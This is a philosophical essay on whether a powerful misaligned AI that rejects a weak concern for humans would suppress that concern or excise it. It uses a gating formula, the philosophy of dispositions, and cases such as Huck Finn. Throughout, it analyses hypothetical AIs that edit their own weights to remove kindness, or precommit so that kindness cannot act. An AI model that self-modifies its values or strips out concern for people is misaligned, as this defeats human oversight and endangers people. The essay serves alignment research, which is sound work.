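# Suppression versus excision of a value an AI system rejects

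## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that has a value it does not want could suppress or excise it. Suppressing the value keeps it from affecting what the system does but leaves in place the internal structure that carries it. Excising the value removes that structure, so that no change of situation can make the value affect the system's behavior again. The difference bears on a long-running argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The argument is about whether a very powerful system, trained on human data but pursuing goals nobody meant to give it, would keep some trace of human kindness.

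Suppose a company trains an AI on an enormous body of human writing, and the AI becomes capable enough to examine its own motives. It cares above all about designing faster computer chips, but it also finds in itself a weak concern for people: other things being equal, it would prefer that existing humans get what they want. The AI considers this concern and decides that it does not want to be guided by it. For the next year, it never favours people at the expense of chip design. Its behaviour over that year cannot show whether it has lost the concern or only stopped acting on it, because it would have designed chips the same way in either case. Any difference would appear only if something changed, such as its work or its training.

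### Why the answer matters

Some writers hope that a powerful misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would spare humanity out of residual kindness, a small remaining concern that existing humans get what they want. Even a very weak concern might be enough, because an AI that controlled the resources of many stars could keep every living person in comfort with a tiny fraction of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who do not share this hope, describe it in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask the reader to suppose that an AI has absorbed a vast number of small preferences from its surroundings, that one of these is for free people to have their wishes met, and that the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it. Soares has argued at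 length with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over how likely such a small concern is and whether it would help humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect reflection to remove any such trace. On another page of the site, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they write that seeds of curiosity and kindness are liable to get "ripped out" once an AI starts to examine and change itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they say that even if developers had instilled a few scraps of humane goals in an AI, the progress "might be undone in an afternoon" if the AI realised it would rather have other goals.

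An AI could prefer to have other goals while still having the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the reader to fill in the step from that preference to having only the other goals, though they do say where the means might come from. The AI could learn to understand and edit its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does), or it could design a new AI that is easier to understand. Excision looks possible in either case, but the AI might not take the trouble, or might not have the means when it first disowned the value. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who find something ugly in themselves, they say only that such people tone it down.

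Optimists make the same inference. They tend to count the kindness that an AI would still endorse after reflection and discount the rest. If the inference is mistaken, both sides have overlooked the possibility that an AI disowns its concern for people but still has it. That might be good for humans. It might also make no difference, if the concern never resurfaced or did so only after the humans were dead.

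### Values, and what it is to reject one

A value is something that a system pursues for its own sake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, someone who likes the taste of orange juice wants the juice for itself, but she opens her car door to drive to the supermarket only because doing so helps her get the juice. Philosophers call her desire for the juice terminal and her desire to open the door instrumental.

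The chip designer's concern for people has to be terminal. An AI that looked after people only because they ran its power stations would lose its reason to do so once it had built robots for the job, so it would have nothing to suppress. Instrumental and terminal concern can be hard to separate, though. Some people drive the same route to the shop a hundred times and end up fond of the route, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI's strategies could get tangled up with its terminal preferences in a similar way. This might happen in a model that earned reward throughout its training by pleasing people.

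A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Values normally come with dispositions (a woman who loves her brother tends to pick up when he calls), but a system can have a disposition without a corresponding value, such as a habit of apologising automatically. Researchers can learn about an AI model's dispositions by putting it into chosen conditions and recording what it does. They would have to infer from this behaviour that the model holds a value, and that inference is often unreliable.

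Reflection is a system's examination of its own motives, as when a man notices that he envies a friend and asks himself whether he wants to be like that. He can only answer by standards he already has. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to argue against the idea that a clever enough AI would reason its way to human values. They observe that evolution shaped people to spread their genes, yet people who think hard about how to live would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm and egg donor clinics.

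Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines this goal, it finds that having the goal leads to very tall cheesecakes, which it counts in the goal's favour. By contrast, an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has reason to fix its predictions whatever its goals are. A system reaches what they call reflective equilibrium when it has examined and adjusted itself until its core preferences hardly change any more.

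Judged by its own standard, the chip designer's weak concern for people passes, just as the cheesecakes do. It fails only by the standard of something else that the AI cares about more. Rejection is a system's judgement, on reflection, that it does not want one of its own values to guide it. It therefore requires a mind with more than one value and some way for one value to count against another.

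People constantly have desires they reject, and the standard philosophical example is an addict. Harry Frankfurt introduced her in a 1971 article on freedom of the will, and a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises the case. The unwilling addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to take it, and she wants the second desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt calls this higher-level want a second-order volition. He contrasts her with the "wanton" addict, who has the same conflicting desires but no preference between them, and therefore rejects neither. The unwilling addict rejects her craving as firmly as anyone can, but her judgement alone does not remove it. Whether an AI would be in her position depends largely on whether it could remove a value it rejects. She cannot cut the craving out of her brain, but a sufficiently capable AI could perhaps do something equivalent.

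The last term is coherence. An agent is coherent when its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is not coherent. A trader could charge her a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, return her to the drink she started with, three pence poorer. Decision theorists usually turn the ranking into numbers called utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that action, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In the standard theory, new information changes expected utilities but not the utilities themselves. If the shopper hears that the juice aisle is empty, the expected utility of driving to the store falls, but she likes juice as much as before.

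Coherence does not by itself require an AI to remove a weak concern for people. A ranking that gives human welfare a weight of one in a billion is exactly as consistent as one that gives it none. And since coherence is a property of choices, an agent could satisfy the definition while keeping an unwanted value, as long as that value never affected its choices.

How well any of this describes actual minds is disputed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that human rationality consists of satisfying preferences as fully as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this for humans, who they say mix terminal and instrumental values together and sometimes come away from a novel or a film with different principles. A coherent agent is therefore an idealisation, and an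 argument about what it would do with a value it rejects needs a further step before it applies to an actual trained network.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

The AI systems researchers can experiment on today are mostly language models, and nobody programs a language model's character line by line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training on vast amounts of data. It adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

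The growing starts with pretraining, in which developers show a neural network a huge quantity of text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Much of that text is by and about people, so predicting it well takes some grasp of what people are like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a pretrained model completed. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, but David has been quietly seeking the same post and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the network has to model what each of them believes and wants. It learns about both loyalty and betrayal from the text, and pretraining favours one over the other only to the extent that the text does.

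Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. To make an assistant, they use dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that the pretrained network can already enact a great many personas, or characters with their own consistent traits, and that fine-tuning mainly selects and refines one of them. Some odd behaviour fits this theory. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would.

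Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues that shows how a network can have a disposition that goes unnoticed. The experimenters trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. Anyone who had tested the model only under other names would have had no reason to suspect this.

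On this view, the chip designer's rejection is ambiguous because either the Assistant or the network that produces it could be doing the rejecting. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute them to the network. If the Assistant concludes that it does not want to care about people, one character has changed its mind, and the network may still be able to produce other characters who care deeply. But the network's ability to portray kindness does not show that it contains a value that steers anything, since a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one.

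Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. One extreme view is that the network has no goals of its own and only runs the characters, as an operating system runs programs. The other is that the network is itself an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. They report evidence that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles learned new abilities from scratch, and they expect that much more training after pretraining would leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. If that happens, a future system's values may come less from human writing, and the system may have less kindness to reject.

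### Today's models and the AI in the case

None of these models is the AI that examined itself and went back to its chips. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that the AIs of the time could no more remake themselves at will than people can, and understood their own weights about as well as people understand their own neurons. When they asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, its wishes included remembering earlier conversations in a more meaningful way. They gave this answer no weight because language models will also report being hungry.

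When a present model stops showing a disposition in an experiment, the cause is nearly always that developers trained it to, for their own reasons, and not that the model examined the disposition and rejected it. Such experiments are evidence about how trained networks store a tendency, how training can suppress it, and what brings it back. They are not observations of a reflective superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything and able to revise its own motives. Such a system might understand its weights well enough to remove a disposition far more cleanly than any developer has, or it might not be a network of the present kind at all. The evidence applies to it only to the extent that it would be built similarly and would have to modify itself with similarly imprecise tools.

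The chip designer's case leaves four questions. What would have to be true inside the AI for its concern for people to be gone rather than suppressed? Which of the two would the AI choose, and what would make removal worth the extra effort? When training has suppressed a disposition in a real network, does the disposition come back, and under what conditions? If concern for people did come back in a powerful AI, would it be a kind that people could live with, and would it return early enough to make a difference?

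## What separates suppressing a value from removing it

We can't tell from the chip designer's year of steady work whether the AI suppressed its concern for people or excised it. The concern is suppressed if some change of situation, short of teaching the AI to care about people again, would make it affect what the AI does. Otherwise, the concern is gone for every practical purpose.

The clause about teaching is needed because almost any capable learner would come to care about people if trained to, even if it had never cared before. Suppose a man who spoke Polish as a small child but has since forgotten it moves to Kraków with a friend who never knew any. If both speak Polish after five years, his childhood doesn't explain why he does. If he can hold a conversation after a month and his friend can't, some of his Polish survived. The same comparison works for an AI, at least in principle.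 Researchers could put the chip designer and a matching system that never had the value through the same change, then see whether only the chip designer comes to act on concern for people, or whether it does so after much less of the change.

"Situation" here includes new kinds of tasks, new instructions, and changes to the AI itself, such as damage or further training on something unrelated to people, all of which could happen to a real system. But a value is not suppressed merely because the AI has had no occasion to act on it, just as someone who likes orange juice does not suppress that liking by spending a week in the desert without any.

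### A model with one gate

A small formula makes the difference exact. Suppose the AI gives each option x, in a context c, the score

O(x) + g(c)·k·K(x)

and picks the option with the highest score. O(x) is how good the option is by the values the AI endorses, and K(x) is how good it is by the value the AI rejects. The number k is the strength of the rejected value. The gate, g(c), depends on the context and runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Suppression means that g is 0 while k is above 0. Excision means that k is 0.

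Say the chip designer has to choose between two sites for a factory. Site a would yield slightly more chips, but a town is in the way. Site b would leave the town alone. Let O(a) = 10 and O(b) = 9.9, so a is better by the standard the AI endorses. Let K(a) = 0, K(b) = 1 and k = 0.5.

Site a scores 10 at every gate setting because K(a) is 0. Site b scores 9.9 + 0.5g, where g is how far the gate is open. With the gate closed (g = 0), b scores 9.9, so the AI picks a and the town is lost. The sites tie at g = 0.2. Above that, the AI picks b, which scores 10.4 when the gate is fully open (g = 1). If the AI had excised its concern, b would score 9.9 at every gate setting and the AI would always pick a.

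More generally, when a leads on endorsed value and b is the kinder option, the choice flips once

g > (O(a) − O(b)) / (k·(K(b) − K(a))).

The numerator is a's lead under the AI's endorsed values, here 0.1. As that lead shrinks, a smaller opening is enough, and in an exact tie on O, any opening lets the rejected value decide the choice, however weak that value is. The hope for residual kindness depends on near-ties, in which the AI gives up almost nothing it endorses by keeping people alive and comfortable.

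Attenuation lowers k without bringing it to zero. If k drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the gate would have to exceed 2 for the choice to flip, and it cannot go above 1. A researcher who opened the gate completely and tested only this choice would see the AI pick a and might conclude that the concern was gone. To detect the concern, she would need a choice in which a led by less than 0.05. Some possible choice is close enough as long as k is above zero. But if k were a billionth, the choice would have to be so close that a rounding error could settle it, and attenuation would be hard to tell from excision in practice.

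A value can fail to guide action in several ways without having been removed. It can be outweighed, as when a driver who would like to stop for coffee keeps going because she is late for a train. This is not suppression, because she took the coffee into account. A value can also be left out of deliberation. Or it can enter deliberation, and even prevail, but be blocked at the point of action, as when a man writes a furious letter every few weeks but has a firm rule against posting letters the same day. The table applies these distinctions to the two sites.

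| Condition of the concern | In the example | What would lead the AI to choose b |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Gate open, k = 0.5, but O(b) is only 9.4, so b scores 9.9 | Any choice in which a leads by less than 0.5 |
| Left out of deliberation | Gate closed, k = 0.5, so b scores 9.9 | A gate above 0.2 |
| Blocked at the point of action | b reaches 10.4 in deliberation, but a last check stops it | Failure of the check |
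| Attenuated | k has fallen to 0.05, so b scores at most 9.95 | An open gate and a lead below 0.05 |
| Absent | k = 0, so b scores 9.9 | Only teaching the value anew |

The formula's single gate is enough for predicting choices, because leaving a value out and blocking it at the last moment both reduce its influence on action to zero. But they leave different traces. The man with the rule, for example, has a drawer full of letters. Researchers can sometimes look for similar traces directly inside a neural network instead of waiting to observe its behaviour.

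The order of the rows is also less strict than it looks in a table. A blocked value can influence action if its check fails once, so it might be closer to action than a value that never comes to mind. But a good check might hold for years, and a chance remark could bring a neglected value to mind tomorrow.

### Packed glasses and live wires

Philosophers have run into the same problem with ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simplest account of a disposition, on which an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. On this account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. But a glass packed carefully in a box would not break if struck, and most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. *Teleological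 Dispositions* discusses a medical example, in which a poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it even if an antidote at hand would stop it. A suppressed value resembles the packed glass because the disposition is still there, but something interrupts the process that would lead from the trigger to the action.

A "fink" works differently, because it changes the disposition itself. For example, a live electrical wire might be attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but nobody will ever get a shock from it. Similarly, an AI could leave its concern for people in place but run a monitoring program that deletes the concern when it is about to affect a choice. A researcher who tried to trigger the concern would get no response and might report that it had never existed, when her own test had caused its deletion.

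To deal with the wire, David Lewis proposed asking whether the object has an internal property that would produce the response if the object kept that property for long enough. The live wire has one (its free electrons, say), so it counts as live despite the device. Lewis's question is close to asking whether the structure that carries a value remains, and it suggests asking what the chip designer would do if its monitoring program failed. His proposal does not deal with the packed glass, which would keep its molecular structure throughout the blow and still not break.

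Tests of this kind can also go wrong in the other direction, by detecting a value that is no longer there. The device on the wire can run in reverse and make a dead wire live just as someone touches it, which corresponds to teaching a removed value again. Lewis imagined a man, the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears it struck, so the dish ends up in pieces even though it isn't fragile. The chip designer might likewise spare a town for purely instrumental reasons. So the counterfactual test must also require that the old concern produces the kind choice.

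One failed attempt to bring the concern out would not prove much either. *Minkish dispositions* describes dispositions that an object has even though it might not display them in response to the relevant stimulus, and treats such cases as entirely familiar. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman build this into their definition. On their account, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible cases, and a greater proportion means it has more of the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to measure proportions among infinitely many possible cases, but the idea is still useful here. A concern that would return in half of the situations an AI is likely to meet is very different from one that would return only under a very unusual combination of circumstances, though both count as suppressed.

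Someone could object that a value that never affects action is not a value, so there is no difference between suppressing it and removing it. If a friend says he values punctuality but has been late to every appointment for ten years, we stop believing him. The chip designer has built on every town in its path, so it likewise seems odd to say it cares about the people in them.

Having a value is partly a matter of what an AI system would do in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems ever to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A wine glass that nobody drops is still fragile, for example. A packed glass that has survived several falls down the stairs is a closer comparison, because the AI has had chances to act on the value. The packing protected the glass, which could still break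 if dropped without it. Similarly, an AI that has passed up chances to act on a value may still have it, so its behaviour doesn't show that the value was removed rather than suppressed.

A harder version of the objection is that the AI's gate is part of the AI, whereas the packing is outside the glass. The philosopher Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass, plus an internal property that would destroy that microstructure if anyone struck the object. He argues that this object is not fragile. Toby Handfield concluded more generally that nothing internal to an object can cancel one of its dispositions at the moment it is triggered, and the view extends to internal masks. If that is right, an AI with an internal gate is not disposed to be kind, whatever else it contains. Several philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, reject this view,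 and the dispute continues.

Choi also denies that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, but he grants that it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, he could grant that the AI is disposed to spare the town when its gate is open. Whether this counts as a disposition to be kind makes no difference to the people in the town.

The objection does succeed in one case, when no change could open the gate. Then g is 0 in every context and k never affects anything, so the AI would behave the same with a strength of 0.5 as with a strength of 500. The structure would still exist, so in one sense the AI would not have excised the value, but the value could never affect behaviour again, which is what excision was supposed to guarantee. It is hard to see how a trained network could have such a gate, since the gate would consist of weights that further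 training or damage could change.

### Resisting a desire and not having it

Aristotle discusses the difference in *Nicomachean Ethics* by comparing two men who never break their rule for the sake of bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. The continent man has bad appetites and takes pleasure in what the rule forbids but doesn't give in to it, while the temperate man has neither the appetites nor the pleasure. Both would stop after one glass of wine at dinner, but only the continent man would have to restrain himself.

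The continent man blocks his appetite at the point of action. In the temperate man the appetite is absent, but that does not imply it was excised. He may have trained it out of himself or never had it, and he would behave the same way in either case.

The Stoics thought continence was not enough. *The Traditions of Moderation and Eradication* traces the debate over whether people should moderate their emotions or eradicate them to Aristotle's time, before there were any Stoics, and finds models for eradication among even earlier philosophers. In the first century AD, Seneca wrote in *On Self-Control* that the Peripatetics (Aristotle's school) keep the emotions in check while the Stoics reject them, and that he could not see how a "half-way disease" could be wholesome.

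Seneca's reason is that every emotion starts weak and grows stronger as it goes on, so a person who allows himself some grief may be unable to stop it when he wants to. The formula above leaves this out because it treats k as fixed. If Seneca is right, a gate that lets a little through also makes k grow, so the next opening has a larger effect. But he makes an exception for the wise man, who can stop his tears and pleasures at will and so can safely have them. His advice to stay off slippery ground is for people like himself and Lucilius, whose control is poor. His argument for removal therefore depends on the gate being unreliable, and it doesn't apply to an agent with complete control of its own gate.

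He also distinguishes the emotion from the aim. Lucilius may keep wishing for the same things as before, but without fear. Similarly, an AI that got rid of something like distress at human suffering might keep an unemotional preference that people get what they want, and the preference is what would matter to those people.

An agent who feels no inner struggle may still have the desire it is not acting on. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a courageous soldier who holds his position under fire. On the ordinary picture, he weighs the danger against his duty and finds that the duty matters more. McDowell thinks this would make him merely continent. For a truly courageous man, the danger is silenced, which means that in this situation he does not see it as any reason to run. He still cares whether he lives, and McDowell says that Aristotle was rightly anxious to avoid any misunderstanding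 about this. Away from the battle, the soldier would presumably still avoid ordinary dangers such as traffic.

In the model, then, the gate is closed in this one context, k is as high as ever, and the soldier feels no strain. Similarly, an AI could sincerely report that human welfare no longer seemed relevant to it when it planned factories, and that ignoring people took no effort, yet still have all of its old concern.

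*Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* describes critics who find silencing an implausible picture of human virtue and think the absence of motivational conflict is enough to distinguish the virtuous person from the self-controlled one. The paper argues that this criticism is at most half right. If the critics are right, the soldier may well recognise the danger as a reason against staying without feeling torn. His concern for his life would then be outweighed rather than silenced, but he would still have that concern in either case.

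Harry Frankfurt raises a different possibility, that a person can have a desire that is not really his. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, quotes the central passage. If a man's arm jerks in a spasm, the movement happens in his body, but he does not make it. Frankfurt thinks some desires likewise occur in a person's mind while he is passive with respect to them, and that in a strict sense we should not attribute them to him. Philosophers call such desires external.

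An AI might well describe its concern for people as something that goes on in it but does not belong to it. Saying so would not change how strong the concern is, just as an unwilling addict does not change the strength of her craving by disowning it. Frankfurt (2005) adds that people who notice and disapprove of what they feel can form "supervisory desires, intentions, and interventions" about it. An intervention might weaken or remove the desire, but disowning the desire provides at most a motive to intervene.

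T. M. Scanlon doubts that attitudes a person disowns belong to them any less than their other attitudes do. Thomas Nagel had pointed out that someone can be envious or unkind and still behave perfectly "by a monumental act of will". Scanlon holds that such envy is still part of the person, even if they reject it, control it and would eliminate it if they could. He also imagines a husband who is certain that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them unprompted, so he makes himself stop and consider them before committing to any plan. She would appreciate the effort but might still reasonably regret that he needed to make it.

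This gives only limited support to the idea that a value without effects on action can still be a value, because the envious man's envy regularly occurs to him and makes things look like reasons. His envy is blocked at the point of action, whereas a value left out of deliberation need not occur to anyone. Scanlon allows that people have attitudes they are never aware of, but he attributes these attitudes because they best explain what a person does, thinks and overlooks. A fully suppressed value might leave very little of that kind to explain.

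### Himmler, Edwards and Huckleberry Finn

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) examines how sympathy and bad morality affect each other, using three people whose principles conflicted, or should have conflicted, with their sympathy for others. Bennett uses "sympathy" for any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune, and calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles. His cases are a good test of the distinction between suppression and removal because he does not sort them that way, and because the rejected value in each is a form of kindness.

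Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS and the concentration camps and organised the murder of millions of Jews. In a speech to SS generals, he said that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and, with some exceptions, had stuck it out and "remained decent fellows". Bennett reads this as praise for men who kept their human sympathies and acted against them. Himmler said his men had been in danger both of becoming heartless ruffians and of going soft and breaking down. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician, Kersten, attributed to a psychic division running through his whole life.

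If Bennett is right, Himmler's sympathy was present and had no influence on his policies. We cannot tell from Bennett's evidence whether it was outweighed by what he saw as his duty or blocked after a struggle. Himmler thought it was to his credit that he found mass murder hard, which shows that an agent can refuse to be guided by a value and still want to keep it.

There are reasons to doubt that Himmler kept his sympathies. The evidence is largely his own testimony, much of it given to men whom he wanted to feel noble. In one speech to them, he said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. Perhaps he felt sympathy for very few people, or perhaps he invented it, and his stomach trouble may have had another cause. Bennett is sure that many of the killers under Himmler did extinguish their sympathies. Their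 conduct during the war would not show whether they had destroyed those sympathies or suppressed them so thoroughly that nothing in the camps could arouse them.

Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, preached that people deserve to burn in hell forever and that God spares some of them arbitrarily. He wrote that the saints in heaven will rejoice as they watch the damned suffer. Bennett says Edwards seems to have avoided any conflict between sympathy and principle by giving up the sympathies that might have interfered, "or not having them in the first place". Bennett hopes that one especially ugly passage is less than the whole truth.

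Edwards comes closest of the three to lacking the value, but even that classification is shaky. He argued that the saints' lack of pity for the damned will not show that they lack a spirit of love, because they will know that it is not fitting to love people whom God does not love. Such saints would withhold sympathy from the damned but still feel it for everyone else, which is closer to McDowell's silencing than to absence. Bennett instead suggests that the passage shows Edwards's own sympathy was weak, since only someone with little ordinary sympathy would suppose that people can adjust their pity to suit an authority. Edwards also never had to act on his view, since he left the tormenting to God.

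Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience troubles him. He grew up in rural Missouri among people who regarded slaves as property and has never questioned that view, so he feels he is robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles for the shore. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot get it out, and says the man is white.

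Bennett points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in and none for his sympathy. Huck fails to do what he believes is right and despises himself for it, without ever deciding that friendship outweighs property. In the model, turning Jim in scores clearly higher on endorsed value, but a few words from Jim open the gate wide enough to overcome that lead. Nobody taught Huck to care about Jim in those few minutes, so his concern easily passes the counterfactual test. It was hardly ever suppressed, though. It had been acting on him all the way down the river, and when he rejected it and tried to suppress it, he held it back only for part of a canoe trip.

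Philosophers disagree about what defeated Huck. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal as Bennett's article, discusses Bennett's apparent implication that when sympathy overrides morality, irrationality has overridden reason. *Re-examining Huck Finn's Conscience* (1980) continued the debate in that journal.

Alternatively, Jim's words may have given Huck a good reason that he had no way to express. McDowell allows that a kind person may lack the concept of kindness and see a kind act only as the thing to do. Huck, however, sees his kind act as the thing not to do. He is more like Neoptolemus, whom Aristotle discusses. In a play by Sophocles, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus fails to keep to the plan because he finds it noble to tell the truth. Aristotle denies that this is incontinence, since the pleasure that moved Neoptolemus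 was a noble one. On either account of Huck, his concern for Jim could affect what he did. The accounts differ on whether that concern entered his deliberation unnoticed or bypassed it.

Back on the raft, Huck decides that doing right is too much trouble and that from then on he will do whatever comes handiest. Bennett observes that the results will be good, because the morality Huck is giving up is cruel and his sympathies are kind. Huck's sympathy can take over without getting any stronger, because the principles that opposed it are gone. The same could happen in an AI if its endorsed goals changed or broke down while its suppressed concern for people stayed the same.

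Bennett describes another route through the example of the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became close to a pacifist. Bennett says experience arouses feelings that can force a person to change his principles. The formula has no term for this, because it holds O fixed while K pushes against it, and in Owen's case K changed O. An AI that changed in the same way might never choose against its endorsed values. It would come to endorse the concern it had once rejected, and would then have no reason to keep the gate closed.

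## Whether a coherent agent has reason to remove a value it rejects

Suppose the chip designer never comes to accept its concern for people, unlike Owen, who came to accept his. It still rejects the concern and keeps the gate closed, but it has just acquired tools that could remove the concern. Doing so would take effort and might go wrong, so the designer needs a reason to try.

People who expect an advanced AI to make its own values consistent often appeal to coherence as its reason to remove a value it rejects. EJT reconstructs their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* in order to attack it. An agent follows a dominated strategy if another available strategy would have served its own preferences better, as the woman did when she swapped drinks in a circle until she was three pence poorer. They argue that any agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it chooses as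 an expected utility maximiser would, and that sufficiently advanced agents will choose this way because they will not follow dominated strategies.

All of this concerns what the agent does, which gives the chip designer a case for leaving its concern where it is:

1. Coherence constrains an agent's choices in the situations it could face, and nothing else about it.
2. A fully suppressed value changes none of those choices.
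3. So an AI that has fully suppressed a value is as coherent as one that has excised it, and coherence gives it no reason to do more.

Nobody could devise a bet that the AI would accept if it had suppressed its concern and refuse if it had excised it.

EJT would say that even this concedes too much, because no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must follow dominated strategies. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such arguments do imply pressure on advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. The chip designer's case holds on either view, because it gives no reason to excise the value even if the strong version of coherence is granted.

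Full suppression also gives the AI everything it wanted in rejecting the value. Frankfurt's addict wants her craving not to move her, and a craving that never moved her again would satisfy that want even if it were still there. An AI could want more than this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent can have final goals about its own goals, such as wanting to be the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. The chip designer might instead want to be free of compassion even if compassion never reduced the number of chips it made, as a man might wish to lose a prejudice he has never acted on. Such an AI would excise its compassion as soon as it safely could, but because of this further goal rather than because coherence required it.

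### If the gate can open

The second premise holds only if the gate stays closed in every situation the AI could face. Suppose the gate is closed while the chip designer works on blueprints but opens fully whenever it talks to people from the town, and a land dealer notices the pattern.

The AI owns site a. After a meeting with the townspeople, it scores a at 10 and b at 10.4, so it pays the dealer 0.05 to swap a for b. The next morning, back at its blueprints, it scores a at 10 and b at 9.9, so it pays another 0.05 to swap back. It owns a again and has lost 0.1. The dealer can repeat this after every meeting. He could also charge up to just under 0.4 for the first swap and just under 0.1 for the second, or nearly 0.5 a cycle. That ceiling is the strength of the concern multiplied by the difference in kindness between the sites. If the AI weakened the concern to 0.05, it would still prefer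 a after a meeting and would not pay for the first swap.

Excision would stop the dealer, because the AI would refuse the first swap. Opening the gate for good would also work, because the AI would make the first swap and refuse the second. The dealer profits from the switching, and coherence doesn't favour either way of ending it. Only the AI's rejection of the concern is a reason to remove it rather than embrace it.

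The AI loses from a lapse even if no dealer is around. If the gate is open when it chooses a site, it builds at b and loses 0.1 by its endorsed standard. Over 1000 such choices, it would lose 1 unit if the gate were open in 1% of them, and 0.0001 units if the gate were open in one in a million. So the pressure to remove the concern is zero when the gate has no chance of reopening, and grows with that chance.

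The AI's reason to remove the concern also depends on how strong the concern is, because no single lapse can reduce endorsed value by more than the concern contributes, which is 0.5 here. A concern with a weight of one in a billion could rarely damage the AI's plans much, so the AI would rarely have much reason to search for it.

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on how self-improving AI would behave, argues in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009) that an AI examining its own structure would consider every possible vulnerability. He contrasts it with firms and animals, which mostly lose the irrationalities that competitors are already exploiting. He adds that the AI would have an incentive to eliminate all its vulnerabilities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and that condition matters a lot for a gate that rarely opens. Bostrom makes the corresponding point about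 beliefs. An agent whose probabilities don't add up will lose to a clever bookmaker, but if it expects to meet none, or has a policy against betting, it loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent.

A policy could protect the chip designer too. While the gate is closed, it could resolve never to change sites within a week of meeting the townspeople, or it could hand that decision to a separate program that has never met them. People do something similar when they give a friend their car keys before a party. The concern would remain intact, and the dealer would get nothing. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent with strategic reasons to adopt a new goal might get the same result by acting, at each moment, as if it already had that goal. The chip designer would be acting as if it lacked a goal it wished it didn't have.

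Precommitment works only as well as whatever enforces it when the gate is open. The AI then scores b at 10.4 and regards its own rule as an obstacle that leaves it 0.4 worse off. A private resolution might not hold at that point, but a signed contract or a locked program might. The AI also can't write the rule unless it knows roughly when the gate will open. Precommitment is therefore an easy way to handle openings the AI can foresee. For the rest, it can only estimate how likely they are and decide whether the risk justifies excision.

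### What reflection would do with curiosity and kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their pessimistic conclusion differently. Their discussion of reflection, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the claim that an AI will judge any proposed change to itself by its current preferences. They say that a serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined may just become more dangerous, not kinder. Wise people who are torn between spite and harmony often choose harmony, but an AI might not have that conflict. It might instead have one between whatever makes it inflame a user's psychosis and whatever makes it hallucinate, and it would use its other strange drives to resolve it.

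This step explains how an AI might come to reject a concern for people. It gives no reason to prefer removal to suppression, because an AI that counts the concern as a flaw by its present standards could correct it either way.

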